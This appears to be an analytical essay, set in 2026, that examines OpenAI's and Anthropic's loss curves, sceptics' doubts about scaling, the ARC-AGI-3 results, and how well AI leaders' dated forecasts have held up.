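A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the curve. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for this. The loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer uses fewer, longer tokens, each one carries more information and is harder to guess. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 on each, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of

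910 / 950 ≈ 0.96

It appears 0.05 worse even though it is no worse, and that difference would hide more than two years of progress at METR's slow rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were. It couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

For this reason, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants laboratories to report bits per byte. That measure divides a model's total error by the length of the original file, so it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

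OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out data. Random error is probably not the main problem, since all the models are tested on the same data. If the gap between two models varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure), 100,000 independent tokens would give the average gap to within about 0.003. A fall of 0.15 is fifty times that margin, though the true margin would be wider because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

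The more important limitation is that the data are all code, and all from one company. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, pointed out that a single perplexity score usually averages over many kinds of language, and they built a benchmark that measures a model's fit to 546 of them. OpenAI's score covers only one narrow kind. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions deciding how much code to include in the training data as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. A company that raised the share of code in 2026 would see its score on code fall quickly, while its models might have improved much less at history or medicine.

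The age of the test could matter too. If the snapshot contains recent code, older models would do badly on it partly because they weren't trained on the software libraries it uses. But GPT-5.2 must have been trained on far more recent code than GPT-4 and still scored about the same, so this explanation doesn't fit the shape of the curve well.

The best outside check comes from Microsoft. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own base model, MAI-2, on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819. Suleyman said this put it "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi. That another company's model scored that low makes it less likely that OpenAI's models did well only because code from its own offices had leaked into their training. The check isn't fully independent, because the two companies have worked together for years, and a single score can't confirm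 the acceleration.

At METR's fast rate, Microsoft's model is four and a half months behind the model at 0.76, and at the slow rate it is 2.7 years behind.

Anthropic published its own curve less than two weeks after OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also shows loss falling over time, and calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Two laboratories with different models and training data now report continued progress. According to PYMNTS, Suleyman warned that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

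### Ability without lower loss, and lower loss without ability

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning and from thinking longer, and those gains made up most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025. The company's best score in Epoch AI's index rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, even though its pretraining hardly changed over that period.

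Epoch AI also found that capabilities began improving faster when developers adopted reasoning models. It can't say which change was responsible, because heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. One of its four measures, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such tight limits.

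Did the rapid fall in loss during 2026 bring a matching gain in ability? Pachocki's main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he says the groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Staff mathematicians then saw one answer after another appear in a single Slack thread, to questions they had long thought about.

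thezvi accepts the story but doesn't think it shows that the lower loss caused the results, because everything else about the models was improving too. A newer model usually has better post-training and more compute for each question, as well as a better base. To separate these, OpenAI could give the older and newer base models identical post-training and the same time to think, then set both the same problems. It has published no such comparison.

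Measurements of ordinary work show less dramatic gains. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data on the length of real tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict, even though pretraining was improving at its fastest during that period. Those extrapolations were already very steep, so the shortfall doesn't show that progress in practical work was slow by historical standards. But a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement clearly didn't produce anything close to a sevenfold acceleration in the work OpenAI's staff could hand over to AI.

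Progress on the broader capability measures has sped up by much less than seven times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes an investigation of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with AI research probably explained most of the speedup.

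nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, proposes a simpler cause. OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for the first change, since they weren't good enough then, so perhaps both companies had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning and Anthropic had it later. If that is right, the doubling won't repeat itself merely because AI is writing more of the code.

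### More compute or better algorithms?

A company can lower its model's loss with more compute, better algorithms or better data, so the loss alone doesn't show which of these OpenAI used. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, OpenAI credits the steep improvement of 2026 in a footnote mainly to long-term research and compute investment and only partly to automation. The footnote distinguishes people's contribution from AI's, but it groups research with compute, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

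Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, summarised Pachocki's argument by saying that clever ideas make the number smaller and that better models are better at having clever ideas. He didn't mention compute. A separate OpenAI post on research automation describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Both views can be right if researchers need many chips to find out which of their ideas work.

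DeepMind's 2022 formula implies that ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, but it is above zero because variable names and the wording of comments will always be partly unpredictable. It must be below 0.68 if OpenAI is right to expect models to reach that loss. The table gives rough estimates of the increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) that each fall in loss would require.

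| Assumed floor | GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 21 times | 6 times |
| 0.60 | 85 times | 24 times |
| 0.65 | 320 times | 200 times |

The formula comes from a different kind of text, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, the next step could take a small or an extremely large increase in scale, depending on a floor that nobody has measured. Mint quotes OpenAI's warning that progress will appear to slow as models approach the floor, while smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That may be true, but it would also make a real slowdown hard to recognise. If the curve flattens in 2027, OpenAI could say that its models were close to perfect prediction, and a critic could say that scaling had stopped producing gains.

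The table also makes 2026 look less extraordinary. At the growth rates usually quoted for the industry, at least fourfold a year for training compute and twofold for algorithms, effective compute would have risen about 1,400-fold between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2026. Even with the highest floor in the table, OpenAI's improvement required less than a quarter of that increase. Either code follows a different curve, or the usual estimates are too generous, or OpenAI's pretraining was still catching up after its long standstill. The last possibility fits the explanation based on saved-up research and unused chips.

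It is still unknown how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms. If the model at 0.76 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, better algorithms and data contributed a factor of about 2 with the lowest floor and 32 with the highest. If it used a hundred times as much, the lowest floor would imply, implausibly, that OpenAI's methods had become less efficient. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Outsiders could then check whether the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, as they would if OpenAI had only added compute, or below it, which would mean its methods had improved.

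## Why do other researchers doubt that scale is enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an American scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it, drawing on a survey with 475 respondents, according to AIhub (2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) took this as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said the month before that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

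AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose their topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Even if only 31%, about 147 people, had answered, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, which still leaves a large majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to answer.

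The result is also weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than it seems, because it concerns only whether known methods are enough. Hassabis, who expects one or two more big breakthroughs, could have answered "unlikely" and still have forecast AGI by 2029. A month later, Tech Brew (2025) reported a different survey, in which 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That question didn't refer to scaling or a date, so the same person could agree with the majority in both surveys without contradiction.

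Sceptics give four main reasons for their doubts:

| Argument | Premises | The laboratories' reply |
|---|---|---|
| The data will run out | Pretraining needs ever more text, and the supply is finite | Models can produce their own practice data, and reinforcement learning opens another route (Amodei) |
| Each step costs too much | Loss falls as a small power of compute, so equal steps need ever larger budgets | Algorithms get cheaper every year (Amodei), and value rises faster than cost (Altman) |
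| Models learn badly | People learn from far less practice and go on learning at work. More of the same training won't give models this ability | Skills generalise as training broadens, and long background texts may replace learning on the job (Amodei) |
| Language models are the wrong kind of system | Intelligence needs a model of the physical world, and text describes too little of it | Large foundation models will be the key component of AGI (Hassabis) |

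### Running out of text and money

The first argument has sound premises, at least for public text, but the evidence so far is against its conclusion. OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, long after people had begun to worry about the supply of text. The company hasn't said how much of the improvement came from new data. A finite supply of text limits one method of pretraining, but a laboratory can change its method.

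The argument from cost is harder to dismiss because it follows from the scaling laws, but it predicts a slowdown more than a halt. Amodei estimates that a dollar buys four times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a company with a fixed budget gets a tenfold increase in effective compute about every 20 months, while one that also triples its spending every year gets it about every 11 months. When spending stops growing, progress would therefore continue at a little over half its former speed, provided that the efficiency gains continue without bigger budgets for experiments.

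Marcus doubts that the scaling trend itself will last. Altman has compared the discovery of scaling to finding a new law of physics. In an October 2025 talk, described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus replied that scaling laws are only "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and argued that the trend had already begun to fade. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence available to outsiders. OpenAI's loss figures later supported his claim for that period, but the steep improvement of 2026 did not.

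### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever's change of mind has drawn more attention than most because he did so much to establish scaling. His 2012 work on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, showed that computation could achieve much more than older methods, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Patel interviewed Sutskever when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, and a section of the published conversation was headed "New ideas are overrated".

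In December 2024 he told NeurIPS that pretraining as people knew it would end. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Companies had liked scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk investment. They knew that more data and compute would bring some improvement, whereas telling researchers to come up with an idea doesn't guarantee one.

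He said that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase in compute removes roughly half of the loss that training can remove. If the floor, the loss that training cannot remove, is 0.60 in OpenAI's figures, then a hundredfold increase is slightly larger than the increase that separates GPT-4 from the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, which solved open mathematical problems. Many people would call the improvement between those two models a transformation. But the newer model also had much better reasoning training, and nobody has measured the floor.

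Sutskever agreed with much of what the laboratories say. He expected the present approach to keep improving and perhaps to earn "stupendous revenue", and he agreed that more compute helps a company build the best system. He also remained confident in neural networks. When Patel suggested that something might be too hard for a model to learn, he replied that this sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he claimed that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out" without producing a system that learns as well as a person. He thought such a system was 5 to 20 years away, or between late 2030 and late 2045.

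This prediction is hard to test before 2030, because a record score or a profitable product would not contradict it. Sutskever also has a stake in it, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, needs ideas to matter more than compute. It had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

Sutskever's historical evidence is good, though. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So a small laboratory may find the next idea, but it may need a large laboratory's computers to show that the idea beats the alternatives.

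### Practice that doesn't carry over

Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and he said models are like a more extreme version of the first. That might explain why a model can pass very hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

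He suspects that the way companies choose reinforcement learning tasks makes this worse. They pretrain on all the data they can get, but they have to decide what a model practises in reinforcement learning, and researchers who want good scores at launch take inspiration from the tests.

Sutskever thinks more compute can make up for slow feedback in reinforcement learning, but he doesn't believe it can make up for poor generalisation. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function would shorten the wait by estimating along the way how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to save compute, but he thinks a model could learn the same things without one,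 more slowly.

Amodei answers that evolution gives people a head start, and that pretraining gives a model part of the same advantage. Sutskever accepts this for sight, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. He argues that if people still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, they must have a better method of learning than models do.

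The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because mathematics may rely on much older abilities, such as planning or a sense of space. Sutskever also conceded that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from scale.

He added that a person isn't an AGI, if AGI means something that already knows how to do every job, because people start out knowing little and learn each job by doing it. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who could go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The laboratories could build AGI as they define it without this ability to learn on the job, because a model that already knows most jobs doesn't need to learn them, though it would still have trouble with whatever is particular to one workplace.

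Someone can believe in scaling computation and still doubt that language models are the thing to scale. Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which is often used to defend scaling, holds that general methods which rely on computation usually beat attempts to copy human thinking, as Transformer summarises it. But it doesn't follow that the best use of computation is to train language models, which learn mainly from what people have written. A system that learned from its own experience would fit the lesson at least as well.

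Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, has pointed out that the best models can solve complex mathematical problems while struggling with "some very dumb problems". Brockman told Kantrowitz that AGI will still be "jagged", but that its worst performance will be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer, according to R&D World. If he is right, uneven ability is compatible with AGI in his sense, though it would matter more in work where a single foolish mistake has serious consequences.

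### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun thinks the laboratories are scaling the wrong thing. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reports that he called language models a dead end for superintelligence in an interview with the *Financial Times*, because language constrains them and they don't understand the physical world. He grants that they are "becoming really good at generating code" and will be useful wherever code is useful, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

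His favourite illustration is a calculation, which he repeats in a clip that circulated on X in November 2026 (the interview itself may be older). IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets it out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve:

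16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has already seen about as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The sums are right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this count, an hour of looking at a ceiling provides 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 24,000 novels of 100,000 words each. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still become as intelligent as anyone else, though they can hear, touch and act.

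Sutskever draws nearly the opposite lesson from childhood. He says a 15-year-old has taken in only a tiny fraction as much data as a model gets in pretraining, and a five-year-old sees little variety because small children spend most of their time at home. LeCun's argument implies that models need a different kind of data, while Sutskever's implies that they need a better way of learning from any data. LeCun's figures also weaken the argument that data will run out, since 16,000 hours of video would contain as many bytes as all public text.

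LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", systems that learn how the world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. His preferred design, V-JEPA, learns from video and spatial data. It is meant to predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore unpredictable detail. To plan how to cross a road, for example, a system needs to predict where the cars will be, but not how each leaf on the trees will move.

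The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's panel report argues that a system can't learn how to act from video any more than from text, and has to try things and see what happens. AMI says its models will also cover the consequences of actions, but it hasn't given a date for the first model.

LeCun has some new evidence for his view. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study on 29 October 2026. They claim that a small, "well-fed" model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Under DeepMind's formula, a model 660 times larger has a size penalty about one-ninth as big, so the small model's advantage must come from its data or its design. That supports the view that size can't make up for the wrong training, at least on the abilities the study measured. It doesn't show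 that a language model would still fail if it were also given better data.

The laboratories have moved some way towards LeCun's view that text alone is not enough, since their largest models now handle images and speech too. His stronger claim, that even these models can't acquire a proper understanding of the physical world, remains open. Some people at Google DeepMind partly agree with it. According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy of DeepMind wrote in a paper that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and proposed letting AI run physical simulations before it derives formulas or writes code.

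### What Astra's results tested

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, has long argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. On this view, a high score on a familiar task proves little, because the system may have practised it. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it works them out, which makes it a much better test of Sutskever's complaint than an exam.

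OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on the ARC Prize Foundation's test in September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation found that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. This result contradicts predictions that systems built around language models couldn't learn an unfamiliar environment quickly.

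Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system. The model was the same both times, so the extra 37 points didn't come from larger-scale or better training. The foundation also said that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because these puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

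Astra's learning also differs from learning on the job. It learned within a session, keeping compact notes on how each environment worked, including the current level and the lengths of the mechanisms. A new employee remembers what they learned on one project and builds on it in the next. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can do this over months.

Marcus saw the notes as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published on the day of the release, he called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He has campaigned for nearly a decade for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and OpenAI had now released a product that built symbolic models of its surroundings. Others also expect symbols to matter. Of the people who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make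 up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

Whether Astra proves Marcus right depends on where the ability came from. If OpenAI built in a symbolic component, then he was right that neural networks needed one. If a neural network instead learned to write symbolic notes through training, the result favours the laboratories, because general training produced what he thought engineers would have to design. Marcus complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

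Marcus held to his other predictions. He expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and thought that Astra would do best where answers are easy to check. Brockman had said at the launch that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created, and a few days later Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Marcus answered that such announcements confuse the debate when nobody first defines AGI, and that Astra falls short of the usual definitions, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports. Altman has conceded that Astra falls short on very long tasks, so this part of Marcus's argument still holds.

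OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. By Sutskever's reasoning, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers may choose training tasks with such tests in mind. The solutions to open problems are stronger evidence, since nobody could have trained a model on answers that didn't exist. They count against the idea that models only reproduce what they have practised. But mathematicians can check proofs, so these solutions don't show that the skill carries over to work that is hard to grade. They also have little bearing on LeCun's claim about the physical world.

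It is also unclear how much of this progress came from scale, because OpenAI has published no comparison that separates the effects of better base models and better reasoning training. Sutskever said o1's reasoning was "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world", so the first reasoning gains probably came more from a new method than from an unusually large amount of compute.

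## How accurate have the leaders' dated predictions been?

Some of the leaders' shorter-term forecasts can be checked now because their dates have passed. Neither the loss curves nor the sceptics' arguments can show whether AGI will arrive by 2029.

Most verdicts on these predictions depend on small differences in wording. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. On its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the document, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A few days later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei predicted powerful AI in two, three or maybe four years, with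 "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". The deadlines from that month range from early 2027 to early 2029.

Reporters can also state a forecast more firmly than the speaker did. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. Kahn reported this as a claim that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

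| Speaker and date | Forecast | What would settle it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" start to "join the workforce" during 2025, with a real effect on what companies produce | Agents doing jobs, and a visible change in what companies produce, by the end of 2025 | Half right. Agents arrived in programming, but most of the change came in 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | AI's share of new code by 10 September 2025 | Missed. Anthropic probably got there in the first half of 2026 |
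| Amodei, March 2025 | A year on, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | The same share by 10 March 2026 | Not reached across Anthropic by then, though "may" allowed for that |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | AI that can do nearly all AI research without people | Open, but behind the pace it needs |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated research intern" by September 2026 | AI completing well-defined research tasks, some of them several days long | OpenAI declared it met, by its own measure |
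| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | AI carrying research forward under human supervision | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A model doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work in six to 12 months | The share of whole projects that AI completes by January 2027 | Open for a few more weeks |
| Altman, August 2026 | A system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026 | Altman's own opinion | Open until 31 December |

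Google DeepMind is missing because the AGI dates that Hassabis and Legg have given all lie in the future.

Only four of the eight dates have passed, which is too few to tell whether anybody is well calibrated, especially since two of those four forecasts contain the word "may". Altman's prediction about agents is hard to judge. Companies did begin to use coding agents in 2025. But at the start of 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, still used them only modestly, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day. If agents had barely changed the work of OpenAI's own researchers by the end of 2025, they had probably not changed the output of many other companies.

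### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The reading most favorable to him is that he meant Anthropic's own. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research a little over seven months after the prediction, used that reading and still judged the prediction wrong. Claude was writing about 90% of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but something like 50% across the company. The company-wide share was closer to 90% only if one counted all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away.

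Amodei had nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists repeated that answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

The share kept rising. In January 2026 a spokesperson put it at 70% to 90% company-wide, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports more than 80% of merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. So eight months after the deadline, the official figure was still not clearly 90%.

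People didn't write all of the remaining fifth, though. Anthropic says it includes lines by Claude that its tracking misses and code that other programs generate automatically. The company also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that was a rise from 100 lines to 800. If engineers had written the whole fifth by hand, they would have typed 160 lines a day, more than they did before they had Claude, which is hard to believe when they now mostly direct and review. If they typed 80 lines, a fifth less than in 2024, their share would be 10%. Anthropic's engineers were therefore probably writing no more than a tenth of the code by hand by the spring of 2026. That fits Redwood Research's estimate that the prediction would take nine to fifteen months to come true instead of three to six.

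By the same arithmetic, Claude could write 90% of the code without making engineers much more productive. An engineer who used to type 100 lines a day and now types 80, while Claude adds 720, has reached 90%. If most of the added code has little value, the engineer gets only slightly more done. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A month earlier, Amodei had estimated that AI sped up the work as a whole by 15–20%.

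If Amodei meant programming in general, which is the more natural reading, his forecast did much worse. Fortune cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub in the United States, and less elsewhere. Use has grown quickly since then. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, though a project counts even if the agent wrote very little of it.

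A blogger at Daring Fireball put Amodei's prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), he instead concluded that Amodei wasn't exactly right, but was wrong only in that his remarks were "too facile".

Redwood Research also tried to put a number on the miss. A forecast of three to six months implies perhaps a 65% chance that the event happens within six months, which leaves 35% for later. Suppose that a sceptic had given 80% to "later". The sceptic's advantage over Amodei is

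log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

where one bit is the credit for having given twice the probability to what actually happened. A single miss of that size is weak evidence against a forecaster. Redwood Research was more concerned that Amodei had called the prediction true when it wasn't, and advised readers to trust Anthropic's precise written figures over his off-the-cuff remarks.

### How much help did the research intern need?

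In a livestream in October 2025, Pachocki predicted that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

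OpenAI therefore assessed its own work against its own definition. It used tasks that its researchers gave to agents between January and July, and another AI system judged which ones succeeded. Success rates generally rose. But over the last six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The share completed without help must be even lower when failed tasks are included.

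The post gives no intervention rate in its text for tasks lasting a few days, which are the hardest part of the definition. A rough estimate is possible. Suppose that the need for help arises at a steady rate and that half of all six-hour tasks get by without any. Three eight-hour days are four times as long, so the chance of getting through them without help is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

The figures end in July, so newer models may do better. Models may also do worse than this on long tasks, because those require more judgment.

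None of this contradicts OpenAI's definition, which requires only that the system work under human direction. Human interns need correcting too. To show that the system had reached their level, OpenAI would have to measure how often supervisors step in when interns do the same tasks, and how much they help each time. The closest thing to such a comparison is the opinion of Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI. At a conference in mid-2026 where OpenAI was recruiting, he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

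OpenAI seems to have met a modest version of its goal on time. Its goal for March 2028 is much more ambitious. By mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation, but very little of their output was high-level planning, and people decided which ideas to pursue and which results to believe.

### Is powerful AI on schedule?

Anthropic never published a test for its forecast, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes one. It defines powerful AI as AI that could do nearly all AI research without human help, nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely at most individual companies, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. It counts the forecast as false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In late 2025, it put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027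 at about 6%.

He also worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. He reckoned that by September 2026, AI would need to make research engineers about five times as fast and succeed at most engineering tasks that take people many months. By December it would have to do essentially all research engineering. OpenAI's figures fall far short of that, since people were still helping with most of the successful tasks that take less than a working day. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals for itself.

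Progress has been slower than Anthropic's forecast required, but the critic's own forecast was too cautious. He extrapolated METR's measurements and expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours. By May, METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours on this measure.

It may never be clear whether Amodei's Davos forecast came true, because "end to end" can be read in two ways. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks inside Anthropic reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. If "end to end" means writing, testing and fixing code, a model with that success rate does most of the job. If it also means deciding what to build and making sure it is safe to release, people still do a large part. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

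### Expecting too little

The leaders have also underestimated or failed to foresee some developments. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI always expected a tipping point but was surprised that ChatGPT was it. He added that when the company began, its founders had no idea they would have to build a product business or would need "such a crazy amount of capital". In 2023, Amodei underestimated how much compute reinforcement learning would use. He told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but that he wasn't sure he would have predicted the direction code had taken.

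By Amodei's own account, his forecasts can be off by a year or two. That is a small error over a decade, but it is longer than the whole window in "late 2026 or early 2027", so readers shouldn't rely on his forecasts to the nearest year.

Altman gave a more recent example on 1 December 2026 when, according to Rediff, he said that few people had expected at the start of the year that AI would tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. Admissions like this should be discounted somewhat, because saying that AI did better than anyone expected is also good advertising, and he was on stage with a company that sells his models. His admission about capital is more convincing, because he was telling investors that OpenAI had once badly misjudged its own costs.

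### Do the leaders believe what they say?

A laboratory benefits when people think AGI is near, because investors accept bigger budgets, researchers want to work where it is about to be built, and governments listen more closely. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic gave its forecast before asking for tighter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Both requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is two years away.

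Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, sees the forecasts largely as marketing. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quotes him saying that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks the warnings of danger serve the same purpose by presenting a company as the only safe operator of something everybody will depend on.

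On this reading the forecasts should tend to be too early, as Amodei's was about code and Altman's largely was about agents. But sincere enthusiasts would make the same mistake. The speakers also have conflicting interests. In January 2025 Altman answered rumours that OpenAI had achieved AGI by telling his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold, Fortune reported. He may have been honest, or he may have wanted to avoid a disappointing launch. Anthropic also said in its submission that developers like itself should have to test their systems if there is evidence of serious national security risks, and such testing would cost it money.

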